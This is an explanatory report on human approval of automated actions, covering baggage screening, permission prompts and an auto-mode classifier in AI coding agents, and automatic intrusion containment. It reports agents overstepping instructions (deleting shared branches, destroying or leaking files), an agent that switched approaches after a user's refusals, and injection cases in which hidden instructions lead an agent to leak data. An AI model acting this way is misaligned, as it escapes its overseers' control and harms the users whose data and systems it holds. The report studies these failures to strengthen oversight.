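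By 2020 researchers were proposing that algorithms screen baggage in bulk while people filter out the algorithms' mistakes, according to *Meta-Transfer Learning Driven Tensor-Shot Detector for the Autonomous Localization and Recognition*. Suppose a million bags contain 100 threats, and an algorithm flags 90 of them along with 50,000 harmless bags. The person who reviews the flagged bags finds a threat in about one of every 560, which is still rare but far more often than the one in 10,000 they would find without the algorithm. Among the bags the algorithm passed, only about one in 95,000 contains a threat. A person who also had to check those bags would get almost no practice at finding threats in them, and would have plenty of reason to trust the machine.

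### Inserting tests among software actions

A SOC could insert fictional attacks into its alerts, or dangerous requests among those awaiting human approval. The more real items there are, the more tests it would need. A centre with 20,000 alerts a day, two of them linked to real attacks, would have to insert about 400 fictional attacks a day to raise prevalence to 2%. At ten minutes each, these would take about 68 hours of work a day, and even at 2% prevalence the 2007 volunteers missed over 40% of threats. Testing approvals of critical actions is more practical because there are fewer of them. If analysts receive 50 requests a day and one a month is dangerous, inserting five dangerous requests a day would raise prevalence from one in 1,500 to about 9%.

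The tests must also resemble the threats that matter. The water-bottle result suggests that crude phishing e-mails will not prepare anyone to question a plausible request to disable a backup account. Realism is harder to achieve in software than at an airport, where the screener judges a single image. Analysts can check login records and change tickets, and those who do would spot a fictional request that left no trace there. Airports have a similar problem. They can prepare complete images of bags containing threats and control their quality, but can use them only where the screener can't see the real bag.

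Missing an inserted weapon image does no harm because the weapon isn't in the bag, but an inserted software action is harmless only if something blocks it after an analyst approves it. The blocking mechanism has to recognise every test without showing the analyst which requests are tests or letting an intruder disguise a real action as one.

Tests that make people more suspicious will also make them refuse legitimate actions more often. In the worked example, returning to the lower criterion raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 10%. With 50 requests a day, that would mean about five wrongful refusals instead of one or two. At an airport, a false alarm leads to a bag search. If the refused action would have contained a real intrusion, the refusal gives the attacker more time, which is the danger of delay that NIST warns about. A SOC that scores its analysts on inserted tests should therefore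 count wrongful refusals too, or it will reward people for refusing everything.

Analysts must also believe that the tests are fair and that an odd request may be real. If they start to assume that anything strange is a test, they may respond less urgently to a real attack, so the system should reveal each test immediately, as TIP does. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to take their scores more seriously if fewer of the images look artificial. Giving analysts false feedback about their results is riskier. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that false feedback helped in the laboratory, but analysts who discovered that their employer had used it would have good reason to doubt genuine feedback too. Drills outside live work avoid most of these problems, but they mainly show what people can catch when they expect something to find.

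## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

Programmers who use coding agents face much the same decision as the analyst who must approve disabling a backup account, but they may face it dozens or hundreds of times a day. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, tests and repairs software, often on the programmer's computer and with the programmer's access rights. It can therefore delete files, publish confidential code or change a live database. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which lets the programmer approve or reject an action before the agent takes it.

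### How a coding agent asks

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text, so a second program, called the harness, carries out the actions it proposes, such as a command that deletes a folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness compares each action with its rules, then runs it, refuses it, or shows it to the user and waits for an answer. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

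Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission in this way by default until August 2026. Users accepted 93% of its prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these high rates don't prove that users had stopped reading. The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

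Practitioners describe the same habit in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests had started to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true shares of skimming and default approval are probably higher.

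Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. A lack of effective user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). The reports can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because few people write publicly about a prompt that worked. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered from the harm, 40% of cases involved permanent loss.

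### The order of checks in auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which replaces the person with a classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules and allows a fixed list of tools that can only read or search. It ignores rules so broad that they would let any program run, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, since programmers keep a history of those files and can reverse a change. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

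The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no and favours blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material at more length and may allow the action. In tests that Anthropic ran before the August change, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

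The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent nor text planted in a document can influence the classifier to approve an action. An action counts as authorised only if the user asked for it. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

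Users cannot authorise some actions in auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To do so anyway, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials, and a SOC could use one to prevent any account that runs backups from being disabled in auto mode.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the process stops instead. The person who takes over after a fallback must judge an action without having followed the work that led to it, which is the position Bainbridge described.

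Users cannot always tell what a refusal has achieved. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from another coding agent, Codex. The agent then stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the user could not tell whether this complied with the refusal. The researchers recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An analyst, for example, might refuse to let an agent disable a particular account, or forbid it from doing anything that stops the backups.

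Claude Code's default mode now depends on the type of customer. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or a Team administrator had already set a different mode. In August, auto mode was still optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic was still promising to e-mail Enterprise administrators before the change, and it gave no new date for API and cloud customers. It also extended the default to most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

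For these users, a person is now out of the loop for most actions, or on the loop if they happen to be watching.

### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment that resembles the inserted tests airports use. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The classifier then judged the same commands.

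The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. Anthropic also reported that 800 commands were caught only by the classifier and six only by the person. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

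| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands (11.0%). If a person had reviewed everything it let through, they would have caught only six of these, leaving 110 (10.4%). They would have caught about 17 if people had been as good at spotting these commands as they were at spotting the other dangerous ones. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also hard for people to recognise.

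This result may not apply to reviewers who see few prompts, because the experiment did not include any. The testers had been answering routine requests throughout the session, while someone who gets three requests a day could spend several minutes on each. Even at the 17% rate testers reached early in a session, a person would have caught only about 20 of the 116.

A reviewer who sees only the actions a classifier has blocked cannot catch the harmful ones it missed, because those have already gone ahead. An organisation that wants a person to catch them has to select actions for review by some other rule, such as sending every critical action to a person whether or not the classifier blocks it.

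The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for programmers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had none of their own code at risk and little familiarity with the project. Knowing the network helped people detect attacks in Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's experiment, and knowing the project may likewise help programmers spot dangerous commands. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to refuse.

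The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases is more favourable to people. Some cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so a person had caught them in ordinary work. The classifier let about nine of the 52 through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed set of changes, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The person who wrote the request knows what they meant by it, an advantage the paid testers did not have.

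Anthropic's other evidence also favours auto mode, with qualifications. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so this result is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

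The evidence supports the claim that auto mode is safer than a person who clicks through prompts all day, but it does not show that auto mode is safer than careful review, and Anthropic does not claim that it is. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

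### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that reading a plan at this stage doesn't hold up work in progress. A plan also describes the work in terms of the user's goal, so the user can compare it with what they wanted without first working out the effect, as they must with a shell command.

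The difference does not measure safety, because people reject plans for being clumsy or incomplete, and Anthropic did not report how many dangerous plans users caught or missed. A plan can also be sound while a command that carries it out is wrong. For example, an analyst could approve a reasonable proposal to "disable unused service accounts" without noticing that the agent has counted the backup account as unused.

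Plan approval therefore works better for deciding what the agent may do than for checking that the agent keeps to it. A plan that named each account would help with both. The analyst could spot the backup account in the list, and a classifier would have a clear record of what the analyst had approved. The classifier lacked such a record in most of the misses Anthropic examined.

### Showing the consequence instead of the command

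Even an attentive reviewer cannot judge what a prompt leaves out. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The missing evidence often comes from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the prompt doesn't show that the report contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

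In November 2026 Hossain's group published a design meant to make such violations visible. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and one sentence describing the combined effect, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer must judge whether it is one.

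Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, 20 on each. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
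| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts, and it is uncertain whether the consequence screen worked better. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated its advantage at 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point disadvantage. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The sentence on the consequence screen can also be wrong or missing. In the researchers' tests, the monitoring software that supplies it failed to identify about one violation in nine.

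The consequence screen gives better evidence than the short description but takes longer to read. An analyst with 50 requests a day would spend about 28 minutes reading consequence screens, compared with 14 minutes reading short descriptions. That seems reasonable for critical actions, but not for every command a coding agent runs. The volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, because half of their requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt in a whole session, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make their results worse.

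Prompts also usually omit whether the action can be undone. Practitioners already consider this, and Salerno's group recommends that prompts state it, along with the means of recovery. But practitioners may be wrong about which actions are reversible. Nearly all survey respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but it can expose a password, and a leaked password cannot be made secret again. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Many respondents did see the danger with sensitive data, which 62% said they would never let an agent access.

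Zhong and colleagues built a file system that moves most of the review to the end of the agent's work. It holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about access that cannot be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. A SOC could handle changes to configuration files this way, but it could not hold back the isolation of a laptop, which stops an intruder only once it takes effect.

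### Rules that people write in advance

Users could also decide once for a whole class of actions and see fewer prompts later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

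One group approved every action individually. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group began by writing four rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved each action and 54% in the group with the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-writers and the group that approved each action was statistically significant. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other participants, but the result was similar when these late recruits were excluded.

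The rules were weak because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which returned most decisions to a prompt. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the group that was asked about every action approved only 40% of the same seven. Yan's experiment does not show why the groups differed. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already been careful, but nobody has tested this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an organisation cannot rely on reviewers' impressions to judge whether its approval system works.

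People's choices about reading private information are the most telling. Of 35 people, 23 chose "ask" for these actions. None of these actions in the simulated day had been requested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with requested work. Keeping the option open was understandable, because people did not know in advance which actions would come up. But "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person may have less time for it, even though it looks like a cautious compromise.

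The second group's results are relevant to auto mode's fallback, which also passes actions to a person after software has flagged them. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users still approved 46% of them. A classifier's flag does not help much if the person who receives it does not know why the classifier raised it.

The tasks were everyday ones with no real consequences, and Yan used four very broad categories. SOC staff could write narrower rules, such as "never disable an account that runs backups without a second approver". Rules like that settle a decision in advance, whereas "ask before disabling any account" only adds prompts.

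### How many requests one person can review

Every rule set to "ask" uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this idea into a formula. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance that they stop a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, meaning the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to fall. After that, reliability drops by s with each further request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan set s at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who has already reviewed 50 requests,

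r(50) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × 25) = 0.5,

so they would miss half of the dangerous actions that arrived at that point. From 65 requests onwards, they would miss 80%.

Turan then simulated a system that scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to this reviewer, using 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. Sending too few lets dangerous actions through without review, while sending too many wears the reviewer out before the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue, so avoiding needless requests is also a security measure.

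These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the shape of the decline in reliability rather than measuring it on people. If reliability falls with load, it is unsurprising that more review can make a system less safe. The formula starts with a reviewer who is perfect when fresh, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. It also has no term for rest, though people presumably recover somewhat during a break between batches of requests. Finally, it is based on the assumption that everyone agrees on which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

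The simulation sometimes supports filtering requests more strongly than it supports removing the human reviewer. Even the best settings sent 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer, because the automatic risk scores were poor on hard cases. A more accurate filter would probably lower the best share, but how far depends on reviewers' capacity, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. A security operations center could estimate its own analysts' capacity by inserting harmless test requests at different points in a shift and recording how many they refuse.

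## Automatic containment of network intrusions

If a SOC waits before isolating a compromised laptop, the intruder can use the time to steal passwords or move to other machines. The delay is therefore more harmful than when a coding agent waits for permission, which loses the programmer a little time. For this reason, some security products contain an intrusion first and let an analyst review the decision afterwards. One example is automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security software.

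### What triggers a containment

Defender collects signals from computers, logins, e-mail and cloud applications. According to Microsoft, it links related signals into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and then contains them. It evaluates the whole incident rather than a single suspicious sign, so for the accountant's laptop it would consider the odd traffic together with the login from abroad.

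Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment, and defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. With 99% precision, only one containment in 100 would be a mistake. This is much more demanding than the 99% catch rate in the earlier example of 10,000 events, where only about 9% of alerts were real. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

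The 99% figure comes from Microsoft, which also decides which detections count as real. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, an outside analysis for security staff, points out that the figure does not predict how often Defender will be wrong on any one customer's network. Suppose precision is 99% across all customers, and one company has as much unusual but harmless activity as the others but only a tenth as many attacks. It would see 9.9 real attacks for every false alarm instead of 99, so its precision would be about 91%. Precision also does not count the attacks that Defender never detects.

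### What Defender does, and what it leaves alone

Defender's main containment actions differ in how much they interrupt.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Other machines running Defender refuse to communicate with the suspect machine |
| Isolate device | The suspect machine cuts off nearly all its own traffic, except to security services |
| Contain user | Protected machines restrict the account's logins and file access, but the account stays enabled |
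| Disable user | The account itself is suspended |

Disabling an account is a critical action, and Defender can take it without approval, which puts the analyst on the loop.

Full isolation, which Microsoft introduced as a preview in May 2026, works only on end-user workstations. Defender restricts servers less severely. The most sensitive servers are domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network, so cutting one off might leave many people unable to work. According to trackr.live, Defender instead blocks particular ports and directions of traffic on a domain controller and leaves the server's essential functions running.

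Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, though this is again a vendor figure. Fenigshtein (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that alerts on these servers are more likely to be real because the servers have less routine activity. A signal too weak to justify action on a laptop may therefore be enough on a domain controller.

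Customers can exempt user accounts, network addresses and groups of devices, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens the protection. An administrator can also put a group of devices on a "Semi" automation level, and the strictest version requires approval for all remediation actions. But Microsoft explains elsewhere that attack disruption still runs without approval at the Semi level. To exempt the group, the administrator has to choose "no automated response". An organisation that chooses the strictest Semi level could easily believe that a person must approve every action on its devices, although Defender can still cut them off without approval.

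### How an analyst reverses it

Defender tags the incident and labels the affected machines and accounts. According to Microsoft, an analyst can reverse a containment by selecting the machine or account and releasing or re-enabling it. The analyst can also choose "Undo" for the action in a central history. Isolation ends automatically after a set time.

Microsoft warns that an attacker may resume the attack if an analyst releases a machine too early. The same could happen if the isolation expires before anyone has investigated. Other software can undo containment by accident. For example, Microsoft notes that a script that keeps every current employee's account enabled could reactivate an account Defender has just disabled.

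Isolation can also be hard to reverse. trackr.live warns that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose contact with Defender once isolated, and an analyst might then be unable to release it remotely. If a laptop is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, the software keeps trying for up to three days. Mac users get no message explaining the isolation, so they may report a broken network to a help desk that knows nothing about the incident. trackr.live recommends testing the release procedure before switching the feature on.

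### How fast it is, and how often it is wrong

Microsoft published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. At 9:23:20, two detection engines flagged malicious activity on a workstation. Defender took 128 seconds to isolate the machine, 102 to decide on isolation and 26 to start and complete it. QNET's analysts took no action during that time and took over after Defender had contained the machine.

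The 128 seconds measure only Defender's response, not how long the attacker had been active. The user opened the malicious file sometime between 8.30 and 9.22, and according to Microsoft's timeline, the attacker was preparing to keep access to the machine before the first alert. Microsoft also selected the case, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done during a longer review.

In an earlier case that trackr.live cites from Microsoft, Defender blocked ransomware attackers about 30 minutes into the attack. These cases show that automatic containment can be fast, but not how fast it usually is. Independent evidence is scarce. trackr.live offers analysis rather than measurements, and notes that Microsoft has not published overall false-positive rates or figures for the time saved. The rate of wrongful containment is therefore uncertain, though it matters most to an organisation deciding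 whether to let the software act alone.

### The case for acting before approval

On 30 November 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, attack tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five of them, including ARTEX and PentAGI. The agency had responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target.

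A network intrusion can go from first foothold to data theft in minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). It quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites a finding by Elastic, which sells security software, that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. If that is typical, a 20-minute approval often comes after the attacker has logged in somewhere else.

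Executives made similar arguments in March at RSAC 2026, a security conference. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reports that Francis deSouza of Google Cloud called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defensive processes during an agentic attack. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said that her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution for large operations. Shaun Khalfan, her counterpart at PayPal, said that his company had already removed people from "some high-confidence use cases".

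DeSouza's company, Google Cloud, sells security products, so it stands to gain from the argument. PayPal's example is more persuasive because the company suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, but Khalfan's claim is the narrowest, and IT Brew reports no results from PayPal.

CISA asked organisations to reduce what attackers can reach, watch for bursts of automated activity, and write and rehearse response plans. For containment, it advised them to designate authorised people to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". This leaves the action to a person rather than unsupervised software, and that person already knows they are allowed to take it. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens also concluded from Countershift, the FBI's own programme against such attacks, that organisations should decide in advance who has the authority to act (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies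 issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

Roth's main remedy is for organisations to remove services, accounts and connections they don't need, rather than to contain intrusions faster. An attacker would then have less to reach, however long the defenders take to decide.

### The case for keeping approval

Other practitioners want a person to approve disruptive steps. Chris Cardran of the security company Splunk told a federal audience in December that people must stay in the loop because some responses "could actually cause some damage", according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. IT Brew reports that David Boda, head of security at the British building society Nationwide, would not let an agent lead his defence today but considers it his job to make that possible later. Erez Yalon of the software-security company Checkmarx thinks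 many organisations are not mature enough to let AI control their security.

Zurier gives an example from Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos. Someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Software would not have this information either unless somebody had worked it out and entered it beforehand.

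The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Khalfan was talking about selected cases with strong evidence, while Boda was rejecting an agent in charge of the whole defence. Both positions allow software to isolate a laptop while a person decides whether to isolate a central server. Neither position includes a way to tell which actions software can take alone and which need a person's decision.

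### A rule for when to wait

Expected costs offer one way to do this. Suppose the software proposes to contain a machine, and the SOC can either let it act at once or have a person review the proposal first. The decision depends on seven quantities:

- p, the probability that the attack is real
- F, the cost of containing a healthy machine
- D, the damage a real attack does per minute
- t, the delay for review, in minutes
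- m, the share of real attacks the reviewer wrongly dismisses
- M, the cost of a missed attack
- a, the share of false alarms the reviewer wrongly approves

If the software acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because it causes harm only when the alarm is false. Waiting has three costs. A real attack does damage during the review, which costs pDt on average. The reviewer dismisses some real attacks, at a cost of pmM, and approves some false alarms, at a cost of (1 − p)aF. The software should therefore act at once if

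(1 − p)F < pDt + pmM + (1 − p)aF.

In an invented example, p = 0.9, D = $2,000, t = 20, m = 0.05, M = $1,000,000 and a = 0.1. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $5,000, compared with $2,000,000 for a central server.

| Expected cost | Laptop | Central server |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | $500 | $200,000 |
| Waiting: damage during review | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Waiting: real attacks dismissed | $45,000 | $45,000 |
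| Waiting: false alarms approved | $50 | $20,000 |
| Waiting: total | $81,050 | $101,000 |

The software should isolate the laptop immediately but wait for a person's approval before isolating the server, although the evidence of an attack is equally strong for both.

With the other figures unchanged, acting at once is cheaper for the laptop when the probability of a real attack is above about 5%. For the server, the threshold is about 95%. If the probability for this server were Microsoft's 99%, the software should isolate it at once, but if it were the 91% found at the company with few attacks, the software should wait. An organisation that relies on an average from other organisations' networks can therefore make the wrong choice about its most important machines.

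Whether waiting for approval is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer. At p = 0.9, waiting is not worthwhile for the server if the review takes more than 75 minutes or if the reviewer approves more than about 60% of false alarms. Roth's hour is just within the time limit. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, and a SOC reviewer who did as badly would mostly add delay. Accurate software may make reviewers more likely to approve false alarms. If 99 of every 100 proposed containments are right, the reviewer rarely sees a wrong one, and baggage screeners miss threats when threats are rare.

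### Where the rule can mislead

The formula assumes that containment fully succeeds once it starts, which isn't always true. In one intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attacker had obtained the credentials for the organisation's entire directory of accounts before Defender acted, which was too late to block the route to complete control. If containment prevents the damage in only half of real attacks, the benefit of acting early falls by half. The laptop result would still easily hold, but the threshold for the server would rise from about 95% to nearly 98%.

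The formula also simplifies by assuming that damage accumulates steadily. An intruder may do almost nothing for ten minutes and then take over a domain controller in one minute, so a short delay can be harmless or disastrous. The formula also ignores the disruption from interrupting service when the attack is real. This disruption largely cancels out because acting at once and waiting both usually end in containment, but it is still some reason to wait.

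F and M are hard to estimate, particularly at a hospital or water utility, where a wrongful disconnection could endanger people. Averaging also hides the difference between many small losses and one large enough to close the organisation. The rule is most useful for showing which estimates would change the decision. Analysts should not be doing this calculation during an attack.

### Four approval tiers

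Reversibility and reach can stand in for F, because a mistake generally costs more if it affects many systems or takes a long time to undo. IT-Online reports similar advice from Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel. He would let AI take limited, easily reversed actions with little or no approval and narrow its authority as the consequences grow. An organisation could apply this in four tiers:

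| Tier | Reversibility and reach | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Act and notify | Quick to undo, with little effect on anyone's work | Quarantining known malware, blocking a known malicious domain |
| Act with a timed reversal | Easy to undo, but stops one person or machine from working | Isolating a laptop, suspending an ordinary employee's account |
| Wait for one approver | Slow or costly to undo, or affects many systems | Isolating a central server, disabling the backup account |
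| Never automate | Impossible to undo, or could endanger people | Deleting a server and its backups, disconnecting equipment that keeps water flowing |

A timed reversal limits the harm from a false alarm that nobody notices. It also lets a real intruder back in if nobody investigates in time. The timer should therefore run for longer than the SOC's slowest normal review, and the software should call an analyst well before it expires.

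For actions in the third tier, the software can restrict the attacker while the approver decides. It could block only the suspicious traffic to the server, much as Defender does with domain controllers. Suppose this stopped the attack and cost $100,000 if it was a mistake. With the other figures unchanged, acting at once would cost $10,000 on average and waiting would cost $82,000. The software should therefore take this smaller step immediately and leave full isolation to a person.

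The fourth tier needs a technical barrier. Slankamenac warns that an agent will probably follow an instruction not to disable a privileged account, but that important actions need a stronger safeguard. Instructions planted in an e-mail or log could also mislead the agent. He recommends withholding the permission or building approval into the workflow so that the action cannot proceed without it. People can still take fourth-tier actions themselves, and an organisation may require two people to agree.

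### Who sets the tiers and how to review them

A SOC can measure how long its reviews take and how often its analysts are wrong, but it usually doesn't know what an hour without the payroll server costs. Slankamenac proposes that leaders decide which processes must not be interrupted and where the organisation can accept having to reverse some automatic actions by hand. He suggests a tolerance of perhaps one or two percent, which is not a measured error rate. Security specialists then configure the software to match the leaders' decisions.

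trackr.live similarly advises agreeing the list of exempt machines with the business and getting it signed before the first incident. The people who run each system should take part, because they know what depends on it. At a small water utility, one of them may also be the person who answers the alert. If nobody is watching overnight, the review delay could be eight hours, and the formula would favour acting at once on almost anything. The better remedy is to shorten the delay, for instance through the shared round-the-clock monitoring that Thomas wants the federal government to fund.

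An organisation can test the software's decisions before giving it more authority. Randall Degges of the software-security company Snyk told IT Brew that companies should log every decision the AI makes, have a person check whether they would have made the same one, and consider removing the person as agreement approaches 100%. But overall agreement is a poor measure for the same reason as overall accuracy, so the SOC should count missed attacks and wrongful containments separately for each type of action.

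*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a more gradual approach, in which a review board decides when an AI tool may move from a proof of concept to shadow mode, and then to controlled production. Applied to containment, shadow mode would mean that the software records what it would have done while people handle the incidents. Evidence would come from replayed past incidents, staged attacks and live work. De La Cruz and colleagues designed their framework for AI-written database searches, which can read data but not isolate anything, and they do not claim to have shown that it works in live SOCs.

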